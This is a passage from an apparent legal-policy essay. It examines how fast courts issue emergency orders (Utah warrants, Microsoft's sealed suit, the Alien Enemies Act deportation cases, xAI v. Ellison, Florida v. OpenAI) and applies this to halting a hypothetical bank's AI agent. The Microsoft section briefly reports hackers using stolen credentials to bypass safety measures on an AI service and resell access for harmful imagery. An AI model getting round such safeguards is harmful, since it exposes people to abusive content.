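But even careful reading would not catch some errors. In March 2020, police in Louisville, Kentucky, killed Breonna Taylor in her home while raiding it with a warrant. The judge had reportedly signed five such warrants within 12 minutes. According to de Figueiredo and colleagues, investigations later showed that officers had lied under oath to get the warrant. A judge who took longer might have noticed how thin the evidence was, but could not have learned from the application that part of it was false. Exposing that would have required someone who knew the facts and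 had a reason to dispute them, and nobody has that role in a warrant application.

### Microsoft's suit against people it could not name

Civil courts can also issue orders after hearing only one side, under Rule 65(b), and Microsoft obtained one in a case about AI. On December 19, 2024, it sued ten people in federal court in the Eastern District of Virginia. CyberScoop's *Microsoft moves to disrupt hacking-as-a-service scheme that’s bypassing AI safety measures* reports the central allegation that they used stolen credentials and custom software to break into the service through which Microsoft's customers use OpenAI's models. According to Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), the group altered what the service could do and resold access to it, along with instructions for making harmful material such as sexual images of celebrities.

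Microsoft filed the complaint under seal, hiding it from the public and the defendants. Law360's *Microsoft Corporation v. Does 4-10 Operating an Azure Abuse Network* (2024) records that by January 10, 2025, a judge had authorized Microsoft to seize a website that the group relied on. The judge therefore ruled within 22 days of filing, and may have ruled much sooner, since the seal would have hidden even an order made on the first day. TechTarget adds that Microsoft obtained both a TRO and a preliminary injunction. On February 27, 70 days after filing, Microsoft announced that seizing the site had disrupted the group's operations.

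| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 19, 2024 | Microsoft files the complaint under seal |
| By January 10, 2025 | The judge authorizes the seizure of the website |
| Mid-January 2025 | The court unseals the complaint |
| By February 27, 2025 | Microsoft has seized the website |
| February 27, 2025 | Microsoft names some of the defendants |

The last row is unusual because Microsoft got its order and seized the website before it publicly identified anyone. Its amended complaint later named developers in Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use* (2025). Several other defendants remained "Does", the placeholder name American courts use for unknown defendants.

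A court can issue an order against unknown people because the applicant may describe the defendants by their conduct. A typical example comes from an earlier Microsoft case in the same court, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Virginia. Its *Temporary Restraining Order and Order to Show Cause Re Preliminary Injunction* (2020) was directed at two John Does "controlling a computer network thereby injuring plaintiff and its customers". An order to show cause requires the defendants to come to court and explain why the judge should not grant the longer-lasting injunction. The unknown people can therefore object, but only after the first order has taken effect and only if they are willing to reveal themselves.

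The order also needs a target, such as a website. The company that registers or hosts a website can hand it over without the owner's help, so it matters little if nobody can find the owner. Microsoft could presumably block stolen credentials on its own service without a court order, but it needed one to take over someone else's website. Hugging Face had no similar target in July 2026, because it did not know whose computers the agents were running on.

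Experience also helps Microsoft, whose in-house Digital Crimes Unit brings these cases. Crowell & Moring (2024), a law firm that represents Microsoft, reports that the same Virginia court unsealed a TRO on November 21, 2024, in a case in which Microsoft and a co-plaintiff seized 240 fraudulent websites. Bloomberg Law's *Microsoft Wins Takedown Court Order for Phony Account Seller* (2023) describes a TRO that a New York court issued a year earlier against a group that sold fake Microsoft accounts. Lawyers who have done this before can adapt their old filings, much as a Utah officer starts from a template, but a bank regulator that had never asked a court to stop an AI agent would have to write its filings from scratch.

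The bank's agent would be an easier target than Microsoft's hackers in one respect, because the developer could stop it without the bank's cooperation, just as a hosting company can take down a site. But unlike a hosting company, which seldom cares who wins, the developer has a contract with the bank and may have its own view of whether stopping the agent is safe.

### When both sides have a claim to be heard

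Nobody in the Microsoft case had a plausible right to keep selling access with stolen credentials, so the judge lost little by hearing only Microsoft. But in the bank's case, the regulator would tell the judge about the missing standing payments and might not know, or might not mention, that stopping halfway would hurt customers too. The judge has to compare those harms before deciding what to order, and the bank knows most about the harm from stopping halfway.

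The usual reasons for not notifying the other side are also weaker here. Police don't warn a suspect because the suspect might destroy the evidence, and Microsoft's defendants could have moved their operation to another site. The bank is easy to find, and its lawyers could join a call at short notice. The one good argument for not telling the bank is that, if it expected to lose, it could run ten times as many agents and finish the migration before the judge ruled. A regulator with evidence that the bank might do this would have a reasonable case for an ex parte order. In most other cases, giving the bank half an hour to respond would greatly improve the decision, though about 5,000 more accounts would be migrated in that time.

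One-sided orders could also reproduce the conflict the court is supposed to settle. While the regulator asks one judge to stop the agent, the bank could ask another to forbid the developer from cutting it off. If each judge hears only one side, both may grant the request, leaving the developer with two incompatible orders. Utah's 98% approval rate suggests that an unopposed party usually gets what it asks for, though the rate is only a rough guide here because officers probably apply when they have a good case.

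The judge on duty would also matter. Some Utah judges approved nearly every application while others approved fewer than 80%, and several officers told the researchers they had held an application until a more favorable judge came on shift. A bank or regulator could do the same if its agent or evidence could wait.

A mistaken TRO is easier to correct than a mistaken warrant. Judges rarely revisit warrants. In an older study of 7,500 criminal cases in nine counties, which de Figueiredo and colleagues cite, defendants challenged physical evidence in fewer than 5% of cases and succeeded in 0.69%. The bank would learn of a TRO at once and could give the judge its side the same day. How much that helps depends on what the agent did in the meantime, so an order made in minutes is much safer when it stops an irreversible step than when it compels one. If the judge had wrongly stopped the deletions,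 the bank could restart them after losing a few hours, but if the judge had wrongly ordered the agent to continue, the old records would be gone.

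## Orders made in hours: the deportation cases of March and April 2025

In the Utah and Microsoft cases, nobody targeted by the orders could respond before the judge ruled. But in two deportation cases in the spring of 2025, lawyers for both sides took part, and the government pressed ahead with sending Venezuelan detainees to a prison in El Salvador while the judges were still considering the matter. Court records give the time of nearly every step to the minute.

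Both cases concern the Alien Enemies Act of 1798, which lets the president detain and remove a foreign country's citizens aged fourteen or older during a declared war with that country, or when its government attempts or threatens an invasion or "predatory incursion". The president must first publicly proclaim the event. In March 2025, President Trump invoked the Act against members of Tren de Aragua, a Venezuelan gang, arguing that the gang had infiltrated Venezuela's government and that the government relied on it.

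### J.G.G. v. Trump: a Saturday in March

In the early hours of March 15, before the White House had published the proclamation, five Venezuelans in immigration detention got wind of it and sued in federal court in Washington, D.C. The case went to Chief Judge James Boasberg. Most of the times below, all Eastern, come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *J.G.G. v. Trump* (2025), the opinion he issued a month later:

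| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 1:12 a.m. | The five detainees sue, and then ask for a TRO |
| About 8:00 a.m. | Boasberg learns that he has the case |
| 9:40 a.m. | First TRO, protecting the five |
| 10:15 a.m. | Their lawyers ask for a hearing on a TRO for everyone in the same position |
| 3:53 p.m. | The White House publishes the proclamation |
| 5:00 p.m. | The hearing begins |
| 5:22 p.m. | Boasberg adjourns until 6:00 so that the government's lawyer can ask about flights |
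| About 5:25 and 5:45 p.m. | Two planes take off from Harlingen, Texas |
| About 6:45 p.m. | Boasberg gives the second order aloud |
| 7:25 p.m. | He issues it in writing |
| 7:36 p.m. | A third plane takes off |
| 7:37 and 8:10 p.m. | The first two planes land in Honduras |
| 12:10 and 12:18 a.m. | They land in El Salvador |

The first TRO came 8 hours 28 minutes after the suit was filed, but Judge Boasberg had known about the case for only an hour and 40 minutes. For most of the night, the court had not yet assigned it to a judge. Utah's system would have alerted an on-call judge at once. Boasberg's staff tried to reach the government's lawyers, but when he heard that at least one of the five plaintiffs was already on a plane, he ruled without waiting for the lawyers.

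The government obeyed this order quickly. Its lawyer emailed to say the relevant agencies had it, and officials took several of the five off planes that were still on the ground.

The order protected only those five. When their lawyers asked for a wider one at 10:15, the government called the request premature and wanted to postpone the hearing until Monday. The lawyers asked whether the government would halt removals in the meantime, and it didn't answer. A promise to pause would have made Monday soon enough. Without that promise, Boasberg set a hearing for 5 p.m., about six hours later.

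At the hearing, Judge Boasberg asked whether the government planned any removals under the proclamation in the next 24 or 48 hours. The government's lawyer did not know. Boasberg gave him 38 minutes to find out, and both planes left during the break. When the hearing resumed, the lawyer said the details raised possible national security issues and suggested sharing them privately. Boasberg disconnected the public phone line, but the lawyer then had nothing to report.

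With hindsight, Boasberg would have done better to forbid all departures until the hearing resumed. This might not have stopped the plane that left three minutes into the break, but it could have stopped the one that left 20 minutes later. He had done much the same that morning, when he ordered that things stay as they were until he could hear the arguments. A judge with questions about the bank's agent could likewise forbid any deletions during the recess.

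Boasberg provisionally treated everyone in custody who faced removal solely under the proclamation as a class, a group that one lawsuit can cover. He barred the government from removing any of them for 14 days. He then told the government's lawyer to inform his clients immediately that anyone on a plane about to take off or already in the air had to come back. He let the government decide how to do this, whether by turning a plane around or by not letting people off.

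The government says that the first two planes had left US airspace before the judge spoke, and that it removed everyone on the third plane under other laws. But when he spoke, the first two were still more than five hours from landing in El Salvador, and they spent several of those hours on the ground in Honduras. After they reached El Salvador, the government handed most of their passengers over to a prison there.

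Bringing people back was possible. Two passengers swore that Salvadoran officials refused to take women or Central Americans, and that the U.S. government flew eight women and a Nicaraguan man back to the United States.

### Whether the spoken order counted

Boasberg's written order referred to the hearing and barred the government from "removing" members of the class under the proclamation, but it left out his spoken instruction to bring people back. Two days later, the government argued that his spoken directions were not enforceable against it and that the planes had left US airspace before he entered the written order, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *J.G.G. v. Trump*. The White House press secretary made a similar argument. Just Security's *Is the Trump Administration Deliberately Violating a Federal Court Order?* points out how carefully she worded her statement,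 which said that the "written order" and the administration's actions did not conflict, and did not mention the spoken order.

The government later argued more fully that "removing" someone means taking them out of US territory, so the passengers had already been removed when Boasberg ruled, and nothing in his written order required their return. It cited dictionaries from the 1790s and an appeals court decision about ordinary immigration law. It also argued that the president's own constitutional powers governed what happened to the passengers once they were abroad, and that no court could review his use of those powers. It quoted Boasberg's remark at the hearing that he was unsure what he could do for people who had already left the country.

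Boasberg answered that the order had to be read in light of the hearing. Everyone there had been discussing the danger that the detainees would end up in a Salvadoran prison, where no American court could help them, and his remark was a reply to their lawyer, who had just raised that danger. If the order had covered only the flight out of the country, it would have made no sense to tell the government not to let people off a plane that had landed. He had also said twice that the written order would record the spoken one, and the government had not asked him to clear up any difference. The biggest difficulty for the government was that five days earlier it had argued in another case that removal is not complete until the person lawfully enters another country.

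Boasberg seems to have much the better argument about what the lawyers in the room understood. But criminal contempt, the offense of willfully disobeying a court, requires proof beyond reasonable doubt that the order was clear and reasonably specific. One more sentence in the written order would have removed the government's best argument.

The same gap could arise in a dispute over an AI agent. The engineer who has to stop the agent probably did not attend the hearing and may see only the written order. During the 40 minutes before the written order appeared, the engineer would have to rely on a lawyer's account of what the judge said. An agent that received such an account would be worse off, because it would have no public record to check it against. It would be safer for judges to put the whole instruction in writing, even if that takes a few minutes longer, and for developers to have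 someone on call who can confirm a spoken order with the court.

The bank could also make an argument like the one over "removing" if a judge ordered it to stop "migrating" accounts. It might say that an account had migrated as soon as the agent copied it, and that deleting the old record afterwards was merely tidying up. The judge would need to name the deletion specifically in the order.

### Obeying an order that turns out to be wrong

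On April 7, 23 days after the flights, the Supreme Court vacated Boasberg's orders. It decided that the detainees had to challenge their removal through habeas corpus, the procedure by which prisoners contest their detention. It held that they had sued in the wrong place because "venue lies in the district of confinement". The justices split on that question, but all nine agreed that the government must give people notice and a real chance to go to court before removing them under the Act.

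Lawyers who file at 1 a.m. sometimes pick the wrong court, and judges who rule that morning sometimes miss the mistake. Emergency orders would be of little use if parties could ignore any they thought were wrong, so American law requires a party to obey an order until a court reverses it. Someone who disobeys can be guilty of contempt even if a higher court later throws the order out, and cannot defend the charge by arguing that the order was invalid.

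There are two narrow exceptions, one for a party that had no opportunity for effective review before it disobeyed and one for an order that was transparently invalid. Boasberg found that neither applied. The government gave notice of an appeal at 8:37 p.m., when both planes were already on the ground in Honduras. It had not asked him to suspend the order, and it never explained why the handover had to take place that night. On validity, the question of where to sue was substantial and divided the higher courts.

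This rule suits AI systems well because an agent or developer doesn't have to predict who will win the appeal. It only has to establish that the order is real and what it requires. The first exception could cause trouble, though, because a company might argue that its agent worked so fast that it had no time to appeal before the order took effect. Boasberg told the government that it had created any such urgency itself, and that would be a good answer to the company as well.

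Punishing disobedience has taken far longer than issuing the orders. On April 16, 2025, Boasberg found probable cause to hold the government in criminal contempt. He gave it a week to say how it would remedy the violation or to name the people who had decided not to stop the transfer. The D.C. Circuit, the appeals court for Washington, suspended that ruling two days later with an administrative stay.

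In August 2025, two of three appeals judges threw the ruling out. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's summary of their opinions, Judge Katsas thought the order was too unclear to support criminal contempt, and Judge Rao thought Boasberg had lost the power to enforce it once the Supreme Court vacated it. In November, the full court declined to rehear the case but left Boasberg free to continue. The government then told him that Kristi Noem, the homeland security secretary at the time, had made the decision after receiving legal advice.

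In April 2026, another divided panel ordered Boasberg to end the investigation. Lederman (2026), in *Chief Judge Boasberg's Contempt of Court Inquiry Involving Blanche and Bove*, argues that senior Justice Department officials had plotted to disable judicial review and that the panel effectively condoned it. The department insists that it complied with Boasberg's order. The full D.C. Circuit heard three hours of argument on September 29, 2026, and many of the judges' questions were skeptical of the government, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court weighs fate of judge's contempt probe over Trump administration deportation* (2026). The judges did not say when they would rule. More than 18 months after the flights, no court had decided whether anyone was guilty of contempt.

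The people on the planes spent about four months in the Salvadoran prison, until a prisoner exchange in July 2025 sent them to Venezuela. In December, Boasberg ruled that the government had denied them due process and ordered it to help them get the hearings they had missed. In February 2026, he ordered it to pay the fares of those who wanted to return for a hearing, and the government appealed. The harm was therefore partly reversible, but the remedy came too late to keep anyone out of the prison.

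### A.A.R.P. v. Trump: three courts in a day

After the April 7 ruling, detainees had to sue where the government was holding them. On April 16, two men sued in the Northern District of Texas for themselves and others held there, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *W.M.M. v. Trump*. Judge James Wesley Hendrix denied them a TRO the next day, in part because the government had told him it did not expect to remove either man while their case was pending.

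Hours later, according to the detainees' lawyers, officials began handing removal notices to other detainees and telling them they would leave "tonight or tomorrow". The lawyers telephoned the court that evening and demanded to speak to the judge. Judges generally may not discuss a case with only one side, so Hendrix told the lawyers to file a motion and said that the government would have 24 hours to respond to it. The times that follow are Central, one hour behind Washington:

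| Time on April 18 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:34 a.m. | The detainees file an emergency request for a TRO |
| 12:48 p.m. | They ask for a ruling or a conference by 1:30 p.m. |
| 3:02 p.m. | With no ruling, they appeal to the Fifth Circuit |
| Evening | A government lawyer tells Boasberg that nobody will leave that day, but reserves the right to remove people the next day |
| Night | The Fifth Circuit dismisses the appeal |
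| 11:52 p.m. | The Supreme Court forbids the government to remove any of the detainees |

The detainees had applied to both the Fifth Circuit and the Supreme Court, and had also gone back to Boasberg, who told them he no longer had jurisdiction. Four courts therefore worked on the same question that Friday. The last ruling came 23 hours and 18 minutes after the emergency request, and 8 hours and 50 minutes after the appeal.

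In a brief overnight order, the Court directed the government "not to remove any member of the putative class of detainees" until the Court said otherwise (Supreme Court, 2025). Justices Thomas and Alito dissented. The Court also invited the government to respond once the Fifth Circuit had ruled, which suggests that the justices did not think they could wait for that ruling.

They acted eight minutes before midnight. They understood the government to be claiming a right to remove people from midnight on. Had Hendrix waited the full 24 hours for the government's response, he would have received it at 12:34 a.m. on April 19, 34 minutes after the detainees were last certain to be in the country, even though the timetable would have looked ordinary and fair.

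### When waiting amounts to refusing

The Supreme Court explained its reasoning four weeks later in *A. A. R. P. v. Trump* (2025). It held that when a matter is extremely urgent and the harm may be irreparable, a judge who does nothing may in effect have refused the order. The Fifth Circuit had counted only the 42 minutes between the detainees' midday request and their 1:30 deadline. The Supreme Court counted the 14 hours and 28 minutes from the emergency request to the appeal, and treated that delay as a refusal.

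The Court also explained why it could not risk relying on the government's plans. Later evidence suggested that officials had driven detainees to an airport on the afternoon of April 18 and then taken them back. In other litigation, the government had said that it could not bring back a man it had deported to El Salvador by mistake. The Court ruled narrowly that the detainees deserved more than roughly 24 hours' notice with no information about how to contest their removal, and that they had to stay in the country while lower courts decided how much more.

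Alito, joined by Thomas, thought this was unfair to Hendrix. The judge had announced his 24-hour timetable before the lawyers filed, and they gave no hint that they would appeal if he kept to it. They then gave him 42 minutes to rule and appealed after 133. He was working on a difficult request throughout, and said he had been prepared to rule soon after the government responded, "if not sooner". Alito also found the evidence thin. Only one of the sworn statements about the wider group said when anyone would leave, and in it a lawyer repeated an unidentified detainee's account, given by phone, of what officials had told him. The government lawyer's remarks to Boasberg came after the appeal, so Hendrix couldn't have known about them, and the same lawyer had said repeatedly that no flights were planned for April 19.

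The lower-court judges were blunter. In the Fifth Circuit's *A.A.R.P. v. Trump* (2025), Judge James Ho complied with the Supreme Court's decision but objected to counting the district court's response time from the middle of the night. He wrote that a district court is "not a Denny's", a chain of all-night restaurants. He argued that nobody had ever told district judges to check for new filings through the night, and that if the Supreme Court wanted this, it should say so and Congress should pay for the staff. His colleague Irma Ramirez had called 42 minutes an "unreasonable deadline". Hendrix had written that a ruling needs "some level of care", which takes time. He was also conducting a criminal trial with several child victims, and April 18 was Good Friday.

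Ho added that in 2021 some justices had complained of having to decide an emergency request in nine days. Their complaint is a fair indication of how much time judges would like, but it doesn't help a judge decide what to do when the harm will happen the next day.

The 42-minute count leaves out a request that had been on file since the night before, and the count of 14 hours and 28 minutes includes hours when most judges are asleep. Counting from 9 a.m. gives about six hours, which is still a long time for a judge to go without ordering even a temporary freeze in response to a claim of removal "tonight or tomorrow." Hendrix could have barred removals until the government responded, as Boasberg had done for the five in March. That would have given him a day or more to decide the hard legal questions, and the government would have lost very little by waiting.

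Ho's practical complaint is harder to dismiss. A party with an urgent request at 1 a.m. cannot know whether anyone will read it before morning, and in both of these cases the hours after midnight were mostly wasted. A rota like Utah's would fix much of this without requiring every judge to stay up. The judge on duty would only have to decide whether to order a pause until morning, which takes less care than ruling on the merits.

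### When a party can appeal a TRO

The federal law that allows immediate appeals over injunctions generally does not cover temporary restraining orders (TROs), which are so short that they would often expire before a court heard the appeal. The exception, which the Supreme Court set out in *Carson v. American Brands* (1981), is an order that has the practical effect of granting or refusing an injunction.

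In J.G.G., the higher courts reviewed Boasberg's orders even though they were labeled TROs. The government appealed both orders on the day he made them. The D.C. Circuit declined to suspend them on March 26, and the Supreme Court vacated them on April 7. The higher courts could have acted somewhat less hastily if the government had waited for a later preliminary injunction, but the TROs were already stopping the government's policy.

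A.A.R.P. raised a less common problem, because there was no ruling to appeal. In his first dissent, from the overnight order in *A.A.R.P. v. Trump*, Alito (2025) objected that the refusal of a true TRO is not appealable and that it was unclear whether Hendrix had refused one at all. He also doubted that the detainees had properly sought relief from the district court before turning to higher courts. By May he accepted that a failure to act can sometimes amount to a refusal, but he disputed that it had done so here.

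Legal scholars disagree about it too. Vladeck, in *151. The Supreme Court's (Alien Enemies Act) Patience is Wearing Thin*, reads the sentence about 14 hours and 28 minutes as a correction of the record and a rebuke to the Fifth Circuit, which he thinks did not take the danger or the delay seriously enough. Paul Cassell, a law professor and former district judge whom Ho quotes, calls Hendrix's service "exemplary" and warns that rulings like this one could distort the work of the lower courts.

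Without the Supreme Court's rule, a judge could defeat a request simply by never deciding it, and no higher court could intervene until the harm was done. But the rule also encourages lawyers who want a different court to set an impossible deadline and appeal when it passes. The higher court then has to decide with fewer facts and no reasons from the judge below. An appeal may also take the case away from a judge who was about to rule.

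The rule sets no fixed number of hours, so the applicant has to guess when a court's silence counts as refusal. The detainees waited 14 hours and 28 minutes, and the courts disagreed about whether that was long enough. In the bank example, a regulator that filed at 5 a.m. on Saturday and waited as long would appeal at 7:28 p.m., with 32 minutes of the migration left. It would have to appeal much sooner, which a court used to working in days might find outrageous.

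An applicant could reduce the guesswork by stating in its first request when the harm will become irreversible and asking for a ruling before then. The bank's regulator could do this precisely, because it can calculate from the agent's speed how many old records will be left at any hour. A judge who knew the deadline and let it pass could hardly claim to have been surprised. The detainees did say "tonight or tomorrow" in their first request, which weakens Alito's complaint a little, but it was midday before they named an hour by which they needed a ruling.

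The losing side in a dispute over an AI system may also want a higher court to suspend an order, as the parties did in Anthropic's case against the Department of War and Amazon's case against Perplexity. The time before the higher court acts is part of the wait in those disputes too.

### Ruling time and compliance time in the two cases

These cases show close to the fastest that federal courts can manage when both sides take part. The lawyers were experts who knew whom to sue, and in J.G.G. they sued before the government had even announced what it was doing. Discovery and filing, which took months in California's suit against OpenAI, took almost no time. The judges also plainly treated the cases as emergencies. The intervals that remained were these:

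| Order | Ruling time | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| First TRO in J.G.G. | 8 hours 28 minutes from the suit | Officials took several plaintiffs off planes that morning |
| Second TRO in J.G.G. | About 8 hours 30 minutes from the request for a hearing | The government transferred most of the passengers to El Salvador more than five hours later |
| Overnight order in A.A.R.P. | 23 hours 18 minutes from the emergency request | The detainees were still in US custody four weeks later |

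The judges spent little of that time deciding. In the first J.G.G. order, no judge saw the papers for most of the night, and in the second, the parties waited about six hours for a hearing. In A.A.R.P., the first judge was waiting for a response. A court could shorten each of these waits by keeping a judge on call and freezing the situation before asking for arguments. With those changes, a ruling within two hours of a request seems achievable, and Boasberg ruled that quickly on a Saturday once he knew about the case.

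An order within two hours would save most of the bank's old records. If the case moved at the pace of J.G.G., a regulator that filed at 5 a.m. would get its order at about 1:30 p.m., after the agent had moved 175,000 of the 240,000 accounts. At the pace of A.A.R.P., the order would come at 4:18 a.m. on Sunday, more than eight hours after the agent had finished.

Compliance is harder to predict from the time available. The government complied with the first J.G.G. order within hours but never complied with the second as Boasberg read it, though it had the same lawyers and officials that day and more than five hours to act. The difference may lie in what each order required. The first J.G.G. order and the A.A.R.P. order barred the government from doing something it had not yet done. The second J.G.G. order required it to interrupt an operation already under way and bring people back, which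 took more effort and left more room to argue that the removals had already happened.

Three orders are too few to prove this, and there are other explanations. Sparing five named people was a small concession, and officials may have been warier of defying the Supreme Court than a single district judge. But the pattern is likely to hold for AI agents, for a technical reason as well as a human one. A developer can stop an agent before its next step almost instantly, but reversing its earlier steps may take days or be impossible. A court that rules late will therefore often have to order a reversal, which is less likely to be obeyed than an order to stop.

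## Emergency requests refused or left waiting: xAI v. Ellison and Florida v. OpenAI

Microsoft and the Venezuelan detainees eventually got emergency orders, but many applicants do not. In July 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, asked a federal judge in Minnesota to block a ban on one use of its product, and the judge refused a TRO within two days. That September, Florida asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent safeguards. No ruling appears in news coverage up to early December, nearly ten weeks later.

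### A ban on one use of Grok

Minnesota's law bans "nudification" technology, which uses AI to add a realistic intimate body part to a picture that did not show one. The penalty is $500,000 for each violation. Most of these dates come from AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| About the start of May | Minnesota enacts the ban |
| July 27 | xAI sues Keith Ellison, the state's attorney general |
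| July 29 | xAI asks for a TRO and a preliminary injunction |
| July 31 | Judge Donovan Frank refuses the TRO |
| August 1 | The ban takes effect |
| August 19 | Frank holds a hearing |
| September 4 | Frank refuses the preliminary injunction, and xAI appeals |

xAI's chatbot, Grok, had already shown how fast such a tool can work. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in the 11 days from December 29, 2025 to January 8, 2026. That is roughly 11,400 an hour, slightly more than the number of accounts the bank's agent moves. The estimate covers every sexualized image, including any that users made of themselves or of nobody real, so it does not show how many people Grok's users harmed.

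X, the social network where Grok posted the images, restricted the feature in mid-January, and Grok was probably making them much more slowly by summer. But if a victim had asked for an order against xAI at the peak and waited two days for a ruling, Grok would have made about 545,000 more images. Grok was responding to users, not pursuing its own task, so xAI could have complied by switching off one feature. The copies already in circulation would have been a bigger problem for the victims.

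### Why the judge refused

xAI argued that the ban violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. It wanted an injunction before the ban took effect, or at least a TRO if the state would not promise to hold off enforcement. Frank's reasons for refusing the TRO take up less than two pages in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026). xAI had filed its request nearly three months after the law was signed and three days before it took effect, and a delay like that "suggests that harm is not immediate". He cited an earlier Minnesota case in which the court held that a challenger could have sued on the day the state enacted the law.

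Frank had asked both sides to agree to leave things as they were while he heard the case on a normal schedule. They could not agree, so he set a faster schedule, with the state's response due on August 12, xAI's reply due on August 17 and the hearing on August 19.

His reason for refusing the TRO is a little odd if taken literally, because the ban had a fixed starting date and on July 31 any harm from it was one day away no matter when xAI had sued. The delay is better evidence of how serious the harm was, since a company that expected to suffer badly from August 1 would presumably have gone to court in May. Delay also uses up time that the judge and the other side need. Frank took 37 days to decide the preliminary injunction. At that pace, xAI could have had a ruling before the ban began if it had asked by June 24, about seven weeks after the law's enactment and five weeks before it actually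 asked.

On September 4, Frank refused the preliminary injunction as well, mainly because xAI had not acted diligently. He also found no irreparable harm and held that the balance of harms and the public interest tipped "steeply" toward the state. He did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win.

Mike Masnick, a critic of both Musk and the law, objects to this in Techdirt's *Judge* (2026). He had accepted that the judge might refuse a TRO because of the delay, but he expected the slower proceedings to address the law itself. He thinks the law is plainly too broad. Its definition of intimate parts includes the inner thigh, and it does not require that the person in the picture object. He quotes Kathryn Tewson, a legal expert, who points out that Grok would break the law if she uploaded a photo of herself in a sundress and asked to see herself in a bikini.

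Masnick accepts that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from making such images of others without consent. But he notes that Minnesota's supreme court had already shown how to write a law that would survive a court challenge. In 2020 it upheld a ban on sharing private sexual images, partly because the ban required intent and a lack of consent, and exempted speech such as journalism. He expects a higher court to strike down the newer law eventually, and fears that people will then conclude the courts have approved the apps.

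Precedent gives the critics some support. In *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a plurality of the Supreme Court wrote that losing First Amendment freedoms even briefly is an irreparable injury. The Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, has held that an applicant who shows a likely First Amendment violation has generally met the other requirements for a preliminary injunction. Under that approach, a judge can hardly rule on the request without considering who is likely to win.

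The refusal of the TRO is easy to defend. A judge shouldn't have to settle a hard constitutional question in two days when the applicant could have given him three months. The September refusal is harder to defend, because by then Frank had full written arguments and had held a hearing, so xAI's lateness no longer left him short of time. xAI had also already suffered for its delay by spending five weeks under the ban. The refusal also burdens people who didn't cause the delay, such as users who want to edit pictures of themselves.

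### When the order comes as a surprise

xAI knew about the ban long before it took effect. A party that receives a sudden correction order has no such warning, and its delay can only start when the order arrives. If the regulator's order reached the bank at 11 p.m. on Friday and the bank asked a judge to suspend it at 5 a.m., the judge would be unlikely to hold those six hours against it. But if the regulator had threatened the order in the spring, it could argue that the bank should have come to court then.

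The rule is more dangerous for a company that obeys an order before challenging it. Anthropic did this in June 2026 when the government ordered it to cut off foreign nationals, and its public model returned after 19 days. If talks with the government had failed and Anthropic had then gone to court, the government could have argued that a company able to live with the order for 19 days was not facing immediate harm. If a court accepted that argument, it would be punishing a company for complying while trying to settle, which courts should want companies to do. A company could protect itself by filing on the first day and asking the judge to hold the request while talks continue. It could also ask the government to agree in writing not to use the waiting time against it.

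A company that sues before anyone has enforced an order against it may be told that it has no injury yet. Minnesota asked Frank to dismiss xAI's suit partly because, it argued, the company lacked standing, meaning a real enough injury to bring a case. The parties then agreed to put that request on hold until he had ruled on the injunction. Waiting for enforcement carries a different risk, since the company may then be told that it should have sued sooner.

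Software updates can also surprise users by changing an AI without their consent. In a decision published by the Vermont Judiciary, a Mr. Brunell sought a TRO against updates that he said would destroy four "autonomous presences". The court noted that he relied mainly on the loss of the entities themselves, and less on his own loss of contact with them. This is a problem because Vermont's rule requires immediate and irreparable injury "to the applicant". A user who wants to stop an update would do better to show what he himself would lose, such as work that depends on the old version.

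Courts may also need a different measure of delay when an AI agent is involved. Judges are used to counting delay in weeks or months, and on that scale every request in the bank example is prompt. It might be fairer to ask how much of the available time the applicant used. xAI used all but three days of nearly three months. The regulator traced the fault at 11 p.m., with 21 hours of the migration left, and spent six of those hours preparing its request. If it had spent 20, the judge would have had one hour to decide and as much reason to complain as Frank had. But a refusal then would mostly harm the customers whose records the agent was about to delete.

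### Florida asks a court to halt development

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on June 1, 2026, in the Highlands County circuit court, a state trial court. The Florida Attorney General's Office's *Complaint* (2026) is stamped 9:34 that morning. The case made little progress for more than three months because the two sides were arguing about which court should hear it.

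OpenAI moved the case to federal court, where it went to Judge Aileen Cannon (WQCS, *OpenAI lawsuit lands in Fort Pierce federal court before Judge Aileen Cannon*, 2026). Florida asked for the case to be returned to state court, calling OpenAI's arguments "frivolous" and "preposterous" and accusing the company of trying to delay the case (Mealey's, *Florida Says Negligence Suit Belongs In State Court And OpenAI Knows It*, 2026). On September 10, 101 days after Florida first filed, Mealey's reported that the federal court had found that it lacked jurisdiction and sent the case back to state court (*Judge Sends Florida’s Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026).

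On September 28, Uthmeier asked the state court for a temporary injunction, roughly Florida's name for a preliminary injunction. The most ambitious part of the request would stop OpenAI from developing new models without what the state calls "third-party approved safety guardrails" (quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026). The rest concerns ChatGPT. *Florida Attorney General Seeks Halt to OpenAI Development* (Rohrer, 2026) lists requests to keep minors off it, to stop it from soliciting engagement, and to stop OpenAI from giving it human attributes or advertising it as safe, accurate or reliable. Florida also wants OpenAI to stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

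Florida based much of its case on statements by people connected with OpenAI. It told the court that OpenAI itself concedes an "existential risk" to humankind. It also cited Paul Christiano, a board member of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. He had said that month that he saw a meaningful risk of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term, and that OpenAI was not on track to reduce it to an acceptable level. Stan (2026) reports in *Stop calling it safe* that the state described the injunction as a rare one that the defendants had "publicly endorsed", and said they had asked the government to "tie them to the mast".

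In *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, Walker and Lotz (2026) quote OpenAI spokesman Drew Pusateri, who said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves" and that OpenAI wanted to work with states on policies for the entire industry and "not just one company". This is a reasonable answer to the argument about the mast, because a company can sincerely want every developer to slow down and still object to an order that stops only itself.

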